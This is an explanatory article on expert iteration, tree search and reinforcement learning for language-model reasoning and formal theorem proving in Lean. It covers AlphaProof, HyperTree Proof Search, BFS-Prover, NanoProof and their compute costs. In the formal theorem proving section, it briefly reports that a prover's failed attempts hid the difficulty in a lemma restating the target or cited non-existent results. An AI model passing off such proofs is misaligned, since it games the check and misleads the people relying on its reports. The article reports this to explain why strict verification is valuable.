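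*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports much better results from an alternative to tree search. DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The method needed no value model, and DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. The model's success rate on AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt each. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own steps and tried other approaches, doing within a single answer much of what a tree search would provide.

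DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that AlphaZero's method is hard to scale when copied directly, but a better search might still work. In an extract on Feedbagel, the programmer Ayush Tambde cites Finbarr Timbers's suggestion that DeepSeek chose the wrong selection rule, UCT instead of PUCT. UCT ignores the model's own probabilities, which matter a lot when most continuations are useless.

PUCT also has problems with text. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found that AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on GSM8K and an arithmetic puzzle as the search budget grew. They replaced PUCT and its root noise with the Gumbel method and Sequential Halving, which had also helped short searches in Go.

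### A small test in 2026

Tambde ran a direct comparison in *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (March 2026). It uses MCTS to find better reasoning paths and trains the model on them with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines four whole numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small enough for one person to train.

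*PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, a Korean summary of the post, gives the details. Each node was a complete reasoning step. Several searches ran in parallel on the same tree, and a temporary penalty sent them down different paths. A reward of 0 or 1 made training unstable, so Tambde gave partial credit for near misses. With a target of 100, an answer of 90 earned 0.8 and an answer of 0 earned −1.

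Without search at test time, the trained model solved 11.3% of problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each, up from 3.1% before this training. The figure was 7.7% for best-of-N sampling and 8.4% for CISPO, a policy-gradient method without a tree. On GSM8K, which Tambde had tried first, using the tree gave almost the same results as GRPO. Countdown is a favourable case for tree search because it rewards trying combinations systematically.

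The comparison also doesn't hold computation equal. In a discussion of the post, Tambde confirmed that MCTS uses more computation than GRPO to produce each training sample. The result shows that a small model can learn something useful from tree search, but not that tree search was the best use of the extra computation.

### Where the loop is used now

Filtered sampling is often one of several stages in training a general-purpose model. To train R1, for example, DeepSeek began with thousands of conversational examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it sampled answers, filtered them and fine-tuned on the ones it kept, and it finished with more reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data mixed reasoning with other material, partly to improve the model's writing.

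Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the year's frontier models widely use distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, usually another model but sometimes the student itself. When a strong separate teacher writes the answers and a verifier filters them, distillation is one round of expert iteration in which the teacher generates the samples instead of the student. As in Self-Play Search Distillation, the student's progress doesn't make the teacher stronger.

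The full loop, with several rounds, is easier to find in specialised work. The 2026 systems for revising failed proofs and writing program specifications both train on their own accepted outputs. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main comparison and warns that training only on correct answers often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

*Questioning the Questions* (2026) extends self-training to the questions themselves. In its method, R-Quest, the solver also gives feedback on whether a generated question is valid. Over ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters, performance fluctuated slightly, but every round produced a better model than the best one from R-Zero, an earlier method.

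Tree search has returned mostly inside policy-gradient training. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS during training to find reasoning paths that ordinary sampling misses. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, 2026) and *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) use trees to work out which steps deserve credit, without requiring the model to imitate a finished search. When several answers share a first half and then diverge, the difference in their results is evidence about the step where they split.

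### Where the improvement comes from

One explanation for the gains is that the verifier supplies new information. The other is that the model could already solve the problems some of the time, and the loop uses computation to make it do so reliably.

The case for information starts with what happens if nobody filters the answers. For a model trained on its own random samples, the average gradient is

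$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. More sampling alone gives the model no direction in which to improve. Something has to prefer some answers to others.

The signal for choosing among samples needn't come from outside the model, however. Singh and colleagues describe 2022 work by Huang and colleagues that ran one round of the same loop with majority voting in place of a check. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest among many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, and finding it takes only computation. The method fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. More voting won't correct that, so an outside check is needed.

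Other evidence from ReST-EM favours extraction. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems and trained one model on a human solution to each and another on a single model-written solution to each. The model-written solutions worked better, although human solutions should contain more that is new to the model. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Training with ReST-EM also raised the model's pass@k at every $k$ they tested, but usually most at $k=1$, as would be expected if training mainly makes occasional successes more frequent.

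Checking answers with a verifier also doesn't guarantee improvement. In *EvoCoT* (2025), STaR-style fine-tuning on problems that the model had initially failed lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 40.3% to 36.9%. GRPO raised the same model's average to 51.2% in the same number of training steps. Both methods had access to correct answers, so the difference came from how they used them.

Repeated rounds make "what the model already held" harder to define. GPT-J had almost no success with sums of three or more digits, so filtering its first attempts would have left almost no examples to train on. Even without hints, it learned longer sums once it had mastered shorter ones. After further training on longer sums, with hints, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths absent from its training data. The original model may have had the component skills, but it could not have produced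 these answers in any practical number of samples.

What the apprentice learns also depends on the type of verifier. An answer key contains results that people have already worked out, so the apprentice gains a little of their knowledge from each verdict. The rules of Hex contain no winning strategy and a proof checker contains no proofs, so from these checks the apprentice learns only the rules themselves and what enough computation could have found.

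## Formal theorem proving

A proof checker gives expert iteration a stricter test than an answer key does. With an answer key, a language model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which training then reinforces. Lean checks every step, so every proof in the training data proves the statement as written. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that when their system failed on an open research problem, its best attempts often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the target. Others relied on "established" results that don't exist. A hurried human reader might miss either flaw, but Lean doesn't count a proof as complete while a lemma in it is unproved.

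Unlike Hex and Go, formal mathematics has no finite list of legal moves and no opponent of equal strength. In those games, self-play supplies such an opponent, which keeps the games challenging as the player improves. A theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the prover's strength, so if every statement is too hard, the search finds no proofs and the apprentice has nothing to learn from.

### Expert iteration on Lean's library

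Polu and colleagues use a language model with 774 million parameters as the apprentice that writes tactics. They trained it first on 300 billion tokens of web text and 72 billion tokens of mathematical material, and then on human proofs from mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalised mathematics.

The expert is a best-first search that makes up to 512 expansions and samples 8 tactics at each, so it runs at most 4,096 tactics in Lean.

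To decide which proof state to expand next, the model estimates how long the rest of the proof will be. It does this by assigning probabilities to 11 buckets. Bucket 0 means that the search will find no proof, bucket 1 means a proof of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 cover shorter and shorter proofs. The value of a goal $g$ is the average bucket, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$v(g)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=0}^{10} b\,p_b(g).$$

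A goal that is equally likely to have a very short proof or none at all scores 0.5. When the model predicted proof length, one search per theorem proved 56.3% of unseen mathlib theorems, slightly more than the 55.6% proved when it predicted only whether a goal was provable. Predicting length also steers the search towards short proofs.

Each round then has four steps.

1. The current model runs one search for each of about 25,000 mathlib theorems.
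2. From the successful searches, the program collects the proof steps and the proof length of every goal visited. Goals that remained unproved go into bucket 0, even though some of them may be provable.
3. The program combines this material with the human proofs and the results of all earlier rounds, and removes duplicates.
4. It fine-tunes the original base model on the combined data for a single pass.

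Every round starts from the same base model, so no model goes through many fine-tuning runs in sequence. Polu and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all rounds was important for stability. Otherwise, an easy theorem that the model proves the same way every time would repeatedly add the same steps to the data. When a goal has several proofs, the program records the length of the shortest one.

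Over eight rounds, the share of unseen mathlib theorems that the model could prove in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Progress slowed, with each doubling of the number of rounds adding about two percentage points. The starting figure already includes some of the method's benefit. A model trained only on human material proved 46.7% with a simpler search, and training on one batch of its own proofs and length data brought it to 56.3%. That first batch raised the share more than the next eight rounds together, probably in large part because it taught the model to estimate proof lengths.

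The number of training theorems proved in a round rose from 17,390 to 19,476, while the average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. Human proofs of these theorems were in the data from the start. Polu and colleagues suggest that the model improved because it found new proofs of the same theorems, and because each round enabled it to prove slightly harder ones.

The extra computation might have achieved as much without further training. To test this, the researchers ran a second loop in which the first model kept searching but was never trained on the results. They compared the share of theorems that each loop had proved at least once. The loop with training improved much faster, even after an adjustment for the computation spent on training and generating data. That adjustment is an estimate, because the researchers shifted a curve fitted to the search-only results instead of running the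 longer search.

### A curriculum in place of an opponent

Polu and colleagues argue that self-play mainly serves to provide a curriculum, a supply of problems that get harder as the player improves. They replace self-play with a set of statements of widely varying difficulty, without proofs. The model proves the easy ones first, and training on those proofs helps it prove harder ones.

They tested the idea on inequalities generated by a program that combined well-known results such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. One setting, from 0 to 6, controlled how deeply the program nested these results, and another, from 0 to 7, controlled how complicated the expressions were. The program generated 100 statements for each combination of settings, or 5,600 in total. The model also received proofs of 100 other inequalities, all at depth 1.

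Over the rounds, expert iteration proved inequalities of increasing depth, eventually including 6 of the 800 at depth 6. The search-only loop proved none at that depth. Six is few, but the model had no example proof anywhere near that difficult.

The real target was miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems written in formal languages and split evenly between validation and test. Mathlib contains few exercises of this type, so the team wrote formal statements of 327 more, mostly from textbooks for school competitions. They left out the proofs, which take far more work to write. The program attempted each problem eight times per round and eventually proved 100 of them. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

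| Model | 1 search | 8 searches | 64 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the eight rounds | 25.9 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| After rounds on mathlib alone | 27.2 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| After rounds on mathlib, inequalities and textbook problems | 29.6 | 34.5 | 36.6 |

The previous best result was 29.2% with eight searches. The full curriculum helped, but with 64 searches the total gain was about seven problems out of 244. On the validation problems, the corresponding gain was twice as large, from 41.2% to 47.3%. Polu and colleagues thought the model's main weakness was that it could not string together more than two or three non-trivial reasoning steps.

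### Proofs that split into subgoals

Many tactics replace one goal with several. To prove by induction on $k$ that $n\le m$ implies $n+k\le m+k$, you have to prove the case $k=0$ and the step from $k$ to $k+1$. The tactic helps only if both can be proved. Polu and colleagues gave the model all the open goals as a single state. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) instead made each subgoal a separate node wherever possible, which lets the search work on subgoals in parallel and reuse their proofs.

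This changes the tree search. It is as if the prover picks a tactic and an opponent then picks which subgoal it must prove. Ordinary MCTS follows one path per simulation and could keep missing a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. HyperTree Proof Search follows all of them:

1. Selection: starting from the theorem, the search picks a tactic with a rule such as PUCT, then does the same for every subgoal that the tactic leaves. It continues until it has a partial proof whose ends are all either solved or unexplored.
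2. Expansion: the model writes tactics for each unexplored goal, and the proof assistant runs them. Valid tactics add new subgoals.
3. Backup: a solved goal gets the value 1 and a dead end gets 0. For the rest, a trained critic estimates the probability of finding a proof. The value of each goal further up is the product of the values of its subgoals $c$,

$$v(g)=\prod_{c} v(c).$$

Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals with values 0.9 and 0.1, and another leaves a single subgoal with value 0.3. The first tactic scores 0.09, the product of its subgoals' values, so the second is better. Averaging would have given the first a misleading 0.5. The product treats the subgoals as independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. Expanding several goals per simulation is practical because most tactics leave only one or two subgoals.

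The best training target also differed from the one in board games. In Hex, training on visit shares produced a stronger network than training on the chosen move alone. Lample and colleagues tried a similar target, along with several ways of training only on steps from completed proofs. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved in two of their test environments. Metamath is a proof system whose only rule is substitution, and Equations is a simple environment the team built for proving identities such as $\cosh(3x)=4\cosh^3x-3\cosh x$.

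| Training data | Metamath, validation | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics in proportion to the search's preferences | 51.6 | 37.5 |
| All proofs found of the theorem | 57.4 | 37.5 |
| Only the shortest proof of the theorem | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Only the shortest proofs of all solved goals | 65.0 | 78.1 |

A likely reason is that a second-best move in Hex is usually still playable, whereas a tactic with many visits may lead to a goal that has no proof. The gaps were much smaller on the Metamath test set, with 54.4% for the first row and 57.4% for the third.

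On Equations, performance also depended on how the critic was trained. Labeling every unproved goal as impossible, much as the 2022 Lean system had done, gave 63.1%, worse than the 65.6% with no critic. Labeling those goals with the search's own estimates gave 78.1%. On Metamath, the two kinds of labels gave nearly the same result.

Lample and colleagues updated the searching model every five minutes, and it learned faster than with updates every hour or every six hours. Frequent updates had shown the same advantage in the Hex experiments. Lample and colleagues call their schedule "online training" and reserve "expert iteration" for the slower ones, but the loop is the same. They also ran searches with a model that was never updated. It levelled off at 66% of Metamath's validation theorems solved, while the model that kept learning passed 74% with the same number of attempts. This comparison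 leaves out the compute used for training.

After training on mathlib and the 327 textbook problems, the full system proved 40.6% of miniF2F's test problems with 64 searches per problem, compared with 36.6% for the earlier Lean system. It also proved 139 of the textbook problems, up from 100, with slightly less computation. These gains can't be attributed to the new search alone, because the model, its initial training and the learning schedule also differed. Lample and colleagues concluded that existing statements would probably not be enough in the long run and that future systems would have to generate new theorems.

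### AlphaProof

Hubert and colleagues addressed that shortage for DeepMind's AlphaProof by using a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Even a mistranslation can be useful, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it.

They trained the translator with a smaller loop of the same kind, modelled on STaR. The translator worked on problems for which experts had written a correct Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the expert version. Translations proved equivalent were added to the training data, along with the reasoning that produced them. The data grew from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000.

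AlphaProof's apprentice is a network with 3 billion parameters that proposes tactics and estimates how many more are needed to finish the proof. After general training on code and mathematics, it learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs before the main loop began.

A program called the matchmaker takes the place of a well-matched opponent. It assigns statements to AlphaProof and randomly chooses whether the search should try to prove or disprove each one. It gives new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time priority over those it always or never solves, and it drops statements that AlphaProof has disproved. Each recent failure on a statement multiplies the number of simulations for the next attempt, up to a limit, so difficult statements get longer searches.

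The search resembles AlphaZero's, with three main changes:

- Subgoals are separate nodes, but each simulation follows only one of them, usually the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. The value of a goal depends on its longest branch, not on the total length of the proof. Splitting a goal into branches of 5 and 5 tactics is therefore better than splitting it into branches of 1 and 9, which encourages balanced splits.
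- The search asks the network for more tactics at nodes it visits often. This helps with the problem that DeepSeek met in its tree search, where a handful of samples usually misses an unlikely but necessary step. With 50 samples, the search misses a tactic with a probability of 5% only 8% of the time.
- The search never commits to a move. A Go program has to play one and start again from the new position, while AlphaProof can keep a single tree for the whole proof and return to any part of it.

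The network trains only on successful proofs and disproofs. It learns to predict their tactics and the number of steps remaining at each point. In each training batch, 90% of the examples come from these searches and 10% from human proofs. Training runs continuously instead of in separate rounds.

As training went on, AlphaProof needed far fewer simulations to solve a given share of problems. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 simulations, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more. This is what we would expect if the apprentice is learning from the search.

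For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs expert iteration again on a single target. Google's Gemini model writes variants of the problem, such as simplifications, generalisations and possible lemmas, then builds on the promising ones until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof continues training a copy of its network on the variants and the original together, and stops when the copy has proved the original. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the average computation per problem. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

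| Method | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | Putnam test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The IMO set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam problems come from an American competition for undergraduates. Hubert and colleagues corrected some faulty statements in miniF2F, so the scores aren't exactly comparable with earlier ones, but the corrections can't explain a jump from about 41% to more than 96%. Training on variants helped most where search alone did worst. But it also used far more computation than search alone, so the table doesn't show how well search alone would have done with the same amount.

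Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof's best-known result more than a year before the full method appeared in *Nature*. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

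Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof tried to refute them. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem, 98% to another and 7% to a third. Both problems it failed to solve were in combinatorics, which was also its weakest area on past IMO problems. It solved 20.3% of those, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

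### Search provers and general-purpose agents

ByteDance's BFS-Prover-V2 continues the line of work begun with best-first search. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL...* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its training as expert iteration. Each round runs about 10 million searches over a pool of about 3 million statements, then trains the model on the successful steps, excluding those to which it assigns too high or too low a probability. When progress stalls, the current model proves all the old problems again, often with shorter proofs, and a new model trains on a selection of these proofs.

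The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, solved 86.1% of miniF2F's test problems. The score rose to 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that had no part in the expert iteration, first broke each problem into subgoals. This removed almost two-thirds of the remaining failures.

In whole-proof systems, the model instead writes a complete proof, and Lean checks it only at the end. The largest such system in the comparison by Xin and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, has 671 billion parameters and solved 88.9% of the problems. A step-by-step prover gets the result of each tactic before choosing the next, which sometimes makes its proofs much shorter. BFS-Prover-V2 proved one competition problem with a single tactic, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used more than 2,000 lines.

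*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), also from ByteDance, argues that step-by-step provers consult Lean too often and that whole-proof systems consult it too rarely. Its prover is an agent, a language model that decides when to use tools. It can submit one lemma at a time to Lean, search mathlib or run Python, and it reuses lemmas that Lean has accepted. Training mainly uses a policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise, so the model also learns from failed attempts. During training, the success rate on the practice problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

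The agent, working with models that plan proofs in ordinary language and turn them into lemmas, solved 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition, and 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 competition. The team left another round, with new data collected by the trained model, to future work.

AlphaProof Nexus, built by Tsoukalas and colleagues at DeepMind, is a more direct test of whether a specialised prover is still necessary. In its basic agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again. The full version adds AlphaProof as a tool and keeps a population of partial proofs. It chooses which proofs to develop using a formula much like PUCT, based on rankings by another language model.

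The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two of the 9 had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler versions on the 9 solved Erdős problems, and the basic agent solved all of them. Neither AlphaProof's tree search on its own nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any.

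The comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, so it can't show which others either version might solve. On two of the harder problems, the full agent cost between half and a fifth as much as the simpler ones, but on most of the others it cost about twice as much. AlphaProof ran without the training on problem variants that it used for its olympiad result.

By October 2026, general-purpose models in a simple loop had overtaken specialised provers on most benchmarks. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave such models an efficient connection to Lean, a way to search mathlib, and a written summary of earlier failures each time a proof was rejected. It did not train a prover. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and eight problems marked as open in a public collection of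 research conjectures. With the same model, it also solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, an algebra benchmark at or above the level of doctoral exams. Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 33%.

h1 can work well with an inexpensive model. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 50, as many as AlphaProof, for less than $0.30 per problem, and it solved 64 with a larger budget. However, *Formal Conjectures* (2026) specifies that AlphaProof's 50 came from tree search alone, so the comparison doesn't include AlphaProof's strongest method.

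The systems differ in how often they consult Lean and in whether their makers trained a model on proofs.

| System | What Lean checks at a time | Main training on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | One tactic | Expert iteration with tree search |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | One tactic | Expert iteration with best-first search |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | One lemma | Policy gradient |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent | The edited file | None added |
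| h1 | The edited file | None added |

Expert iteration is therefore still used mainly in provers that search tactic by tactic, including InternLM2.5-StepProver, and in some that learn from repaired proofs, such as OptProver. Some strong systems still use search. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines MCTS over proof steps with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. But Aarhus University says in an announcement about AlphaProof Nexus that the strongest current systems are typically agents built on leading general-purpose models.

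These results are weaker evidence about expert iteration as a training method than about specialised provers. The basic Nexus agent and h1 use only the expert's half of the loop: they use computation to find proofs and check the results, but never train on the proofs they find. It is unclear how much similar loops contributed to the general-purpose models inside them, because their developers publish few details of the training. The models also differ greatly in size, from a 3-billion-parameter network on one side to some of the largest models in existence on the other. *NanoProof* (2026) considers it an open question whether small models with classical search can still compete when both sides get equal computation.

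## Where the compute goes

Producing training examples in expert iteration usually takes much more computation than training on them, because each example comes from a search or a batch of attempts, and the program discards most of that work.

### Generating data and training on it

Anthony and colleagues, who applied expert iteration to Hex, say that creating the data took up most of the running time. On their machine, which had a single graphics chip (GPU), labelling one position took a search of 10,000 simulations, which lasted 0.3 seconds. Most of their long training run consisted of labelling about 7.4 million moves, which at that rate would take about 26 days on one machine. They describe their search as orders of magnitude slower than the network evaluations in training. Each search calls the network many times, whereas training evaluates each labelled position only once per pass over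 the data.

They estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation, which would take about 7,000 years on the Hex machine. More searching explains only part of the gap. If a game of Go lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games took roughly 9 trillion simulations, about 120 times as many as the Hex run. The remaining factor of several hundred presumably comes mostly from AlphaGo Zero's much larger network and a board with more than four times as many points.

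AlphaZero used far more compute to play games than to train its network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs for playing and 64 second-generation TPUs for training. The newer chips were faster, so the ratio of 78 to 1 overstates the difference in computation, but the difference was still large. For Go, 21 million games at 800 simulations per move would have needed over 3 trillion network evaluations, again assuming 200 moves per game. Training sampled fewer than 3 billion positions.

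The split is less extreme when a language model writes whole proofs without a tree search. In each round of *Goedel-Prover* (2025), the model writes 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements, Lean checks them, and the program keeps one correct proof per solved statement. Writing the proofs takes 64 H100 GPUs 6 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. One pass of training takes 4 H100s 12 hours, or 48 GPU-hours. Generation therefore uses eight times as much GPU time as one pass of training, not counting the CPUs that run Lean.

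For HyperTree Proof Search, Lample and colleagues used 200 GPUs to search for proofs in Lean and 32 to train the model, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Each search GPU had 48 processor cores to run Lean. In Metamath, the ratio was 2 to 1.

Policy-gradient training of language models has the same bottleneck, because the model has to write many long answers before each update. In their September 2026 survey, Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generating answers took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time in each training step. In their own tests it took 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. The share depends on the model, the task and the length of the answers.

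Some of the generation time is spent waiting. A language model writes one token after another, so if every update needs the whole batch, one very long answer can leave most of the chips idle. Speeding up generation helps more when it takes a larger share of each training step. Doubling its speed makes the whole step 1.7 times as fast if generation takes 85% of the step, but only 1.3 times as fast if it takes 49%.

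### What theorem provers cost

Theorem provers vary widely in how much compute they use. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran expert iteration on about 82,000 Lean statements. *ABEL* (Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues, 2024) built on HyperTree Proof Search and trained with only a few hundred examples. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained Reaper-1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that searches for proofs much as AlphaProof does. NanoProof, released in October 2026, also follows AlphaProof's search but trains a 1-billion-parameter network from scratch.

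The table compares their costs. An A100 is an older Nvidia GPU, and a CPU-day is one day on an ordinary processor core. Percentages are scores on miniF2F's test problems unless otherwise noted.

| System | What the figure covers | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Main training | 80,000 TPU-days | 96.3% with 2 TPU-minutes of search per problem |
| AlphaProof | Training on variants of one problem | 50 or 500 TPU-days per problem | 97.5% or 99.6% |
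| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Searches during expert iteration | 21,364 CPU-days | 17.0% of its training statements proved or disproved |
| HyperTree Proof Search | Training | 1,360 A100-days | 41.0% with 64 attempts |
| ABEL | Training | 96 A100-days | 41.3% with 32 attempts |
| NanoProof | Training and final test | 12 GPU-days | 50.8% with 16 attempts |
| Reaper-1 | Reinforcement learning only | 60 A100-days | 79.9% with 32 attempts |

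The figures for AlphaProof's main training and for ABEL come from the compute estimates in *NanoProof*, and ABEL's score comes from the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

InternLM2.5-StepProver reports its compute in the most detail. Its searches used about one GPU-day for every 11 CPU-days, or roughly 1,900 GPU-days. The 14,075 statements it proved or disproved took only 331 CPU-days, 1.5% of the CPU time, and averaged 34 minutes each. The other 68,200 took 21,033 CPU-days, or more than 7 hours each, without producing a proof or a disproof. Wu and colleagues had expected easy statements to drop out early and designed the rounds to give hard ones longer searches, but nearly all the computation went to statements that added no proofs to the training data.

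Most of HyperTree Proof Search's computation improved its score only slightly. After one day, having used about 230 A100-days, the system scored 38.9%, compared with 36.6% for Polu and colleagues' Lean system, which had used about 2,000 A100-days. Continuing for a week raised the total to 1,620 A100-days and the score to 40.6%. The 1,360 A100-days in the table are for a separate run that trained on miniF2F's validation problems.

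### How NanoProof counts

NanoProof's main claim is that it outscored HyperTree Proof Search with about 90 times less compute and ABEL with about 7 times less. These are the two most similar earlier systems, because both treat subgoals separately and get Lean's response to every tactic. *NanoProof* estimates each system's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their nominal top speed and running time.

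NanoProof's own total has three parts:

- 16.3 hours on four A100s for training on text and human proofs;
- 45 hours on four AMD MI250s for the self-improvement loop;
- 11 hours on four MI250s for the final test.

Together they come to $3.8\times10^{20}$ operations, compared with $3.4\times10^{22}$ for HyperTree Proof Search and $2.6\times10^{21}$ for ABEL. The HyperTree Proof Search figure assumes 1,260 A100-days. Lample and colleagues report 1,360, which would make that figure about 96 times the combined total.

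Chips rarely run at their nominal speed, and some get closer to it than others, so these are rough estimates. The systems also used different versions of Lean and of miniF2F, and different numbers of attempts. NanoProof's total includes the final test, unlike the other two, which makes it look slightly worse than it should, but it leaves out preliminary experiments.

NanoProof's total also leaves out something larger, the compute used to translate its roughly 97,000 ready-made training statements from ordinary mathematics into Lean. AlphaProof used about 100,000 TPU-days to produce roughly 80 million translations, or just under two TPU-minutes each. At that rate, NanoProof's statements would have taken about 120 TPU-days, around 25 times its total. The actual figure may have been far lower, partly because people wrote some of the statements. Still, the low total depends on others having produced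 the data, and a team that can download the same data needs little compute to reproduce NanoProof.

*NanoProof* puts AlphaProof's total at about 302,000 TPU-days, some 63,000 times the total for its own system. AlphaProof's figure includes the translations and 500 TPU-days of extra training for each of the 244 test problems. The extra training makes up 40% of the total, but AlphaProof scored 96.3% without it. If only AlphaProof's main training is counted, the ratio is about 17,000. Since NanoProof solved barely half as many problems, neither ratio shows how much compute a more efficient system would need to match AlphaProof.

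Compute figures for provers that start from a large pretrained model usually exclude pretraining. *NanoProof* estimates this compute with the standard approximation of $6ND$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. BFS-Prover, the predecessor of BFS-Prover-V2, started from a model with 7 billion parameters whose family was trained on 18 trillion tokens. That gives $7.6\times10^{23}$ operations, or about 2,000 times NanoProof's entire compute budget.

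Reaper-1's figure of 60 A100-days is also incomplete. It excludes the pretraining of its base model, its further training on Lean and human proofs, and a separate 8-billion-parameter model that finds useful theorems in Lean's library. Leaving out pretraining is reasonable when estimating what a team must spend today, since the base model is free to download, but it is misleading when comparing how much computation different methods need.

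### Making the data cheaper to produce

The simplest way to shorten a run is to search many positions at once, though the total computation stays the same. For Hex, 100 machines could finish the 26 days of labelling in about 6 hours.

Batching calls to the network reduces machine time, because a GPU evaluates many positions together far more efficiently than one by one. But a single search produces positions one at a time, so most programs queue them and continue searching until there are enough to process. While those positions are queued, the search has to choose moves without the network's evaluations of them, so some simulations are poorly directed.

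Anthony and colleagues avoided this by working on many positions at once. When one search needed the network, the processor saved that search's place, sent the request to the GPU, and moved on to another position. This kept the GPU's batches full and the processor busy, while each search still waited for the network's answer before continuing. The method works well for producing training data, but not in a match, where there is only one position to search. Lample and colleagues instead collected several partial proofs from the same search before calling the network, using a temporary penalty to keep them different.

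Searches can also be shorter. The Gumbel method makes very short searches useful, while KataGo, an open-source Go program described in David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), mixes short and long ones. Short searches leave compute for more games, which helps the value estimate because it learns from game results and each game has only one. The move probabilities learn from visit shares, which are reliable only after a long search.

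KataGo therefore gave a randomly chosen quarter of its moves a full search of 600 simulations and the rest a quick search of 100. Only the positions with full searches became training examples. The average move used 225 simulations, so the same amount of computation produced 2.7 times as many games as full searches on every move would have, but a third fewer training positions. Later in training, Wu raised the two limits to 1,000 and 200.

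KataGo's other changes mostly help it learn more from each game:

- The search tries promising moves at the root a minimum number of times, then removes those forced visits from the training target unless the move proved good. This keeps exploration from distorting what the apprentice learns, as AlphaGo Zero's root noise can.
- The network also predicts the opponent's next move, the final score, and who will control each point at the end.
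- Some layers combine information from the whole board, which helps with fights that depend on distant stones.
- The network receives some Go-specific information, such as which groups of stones are about to be captured.

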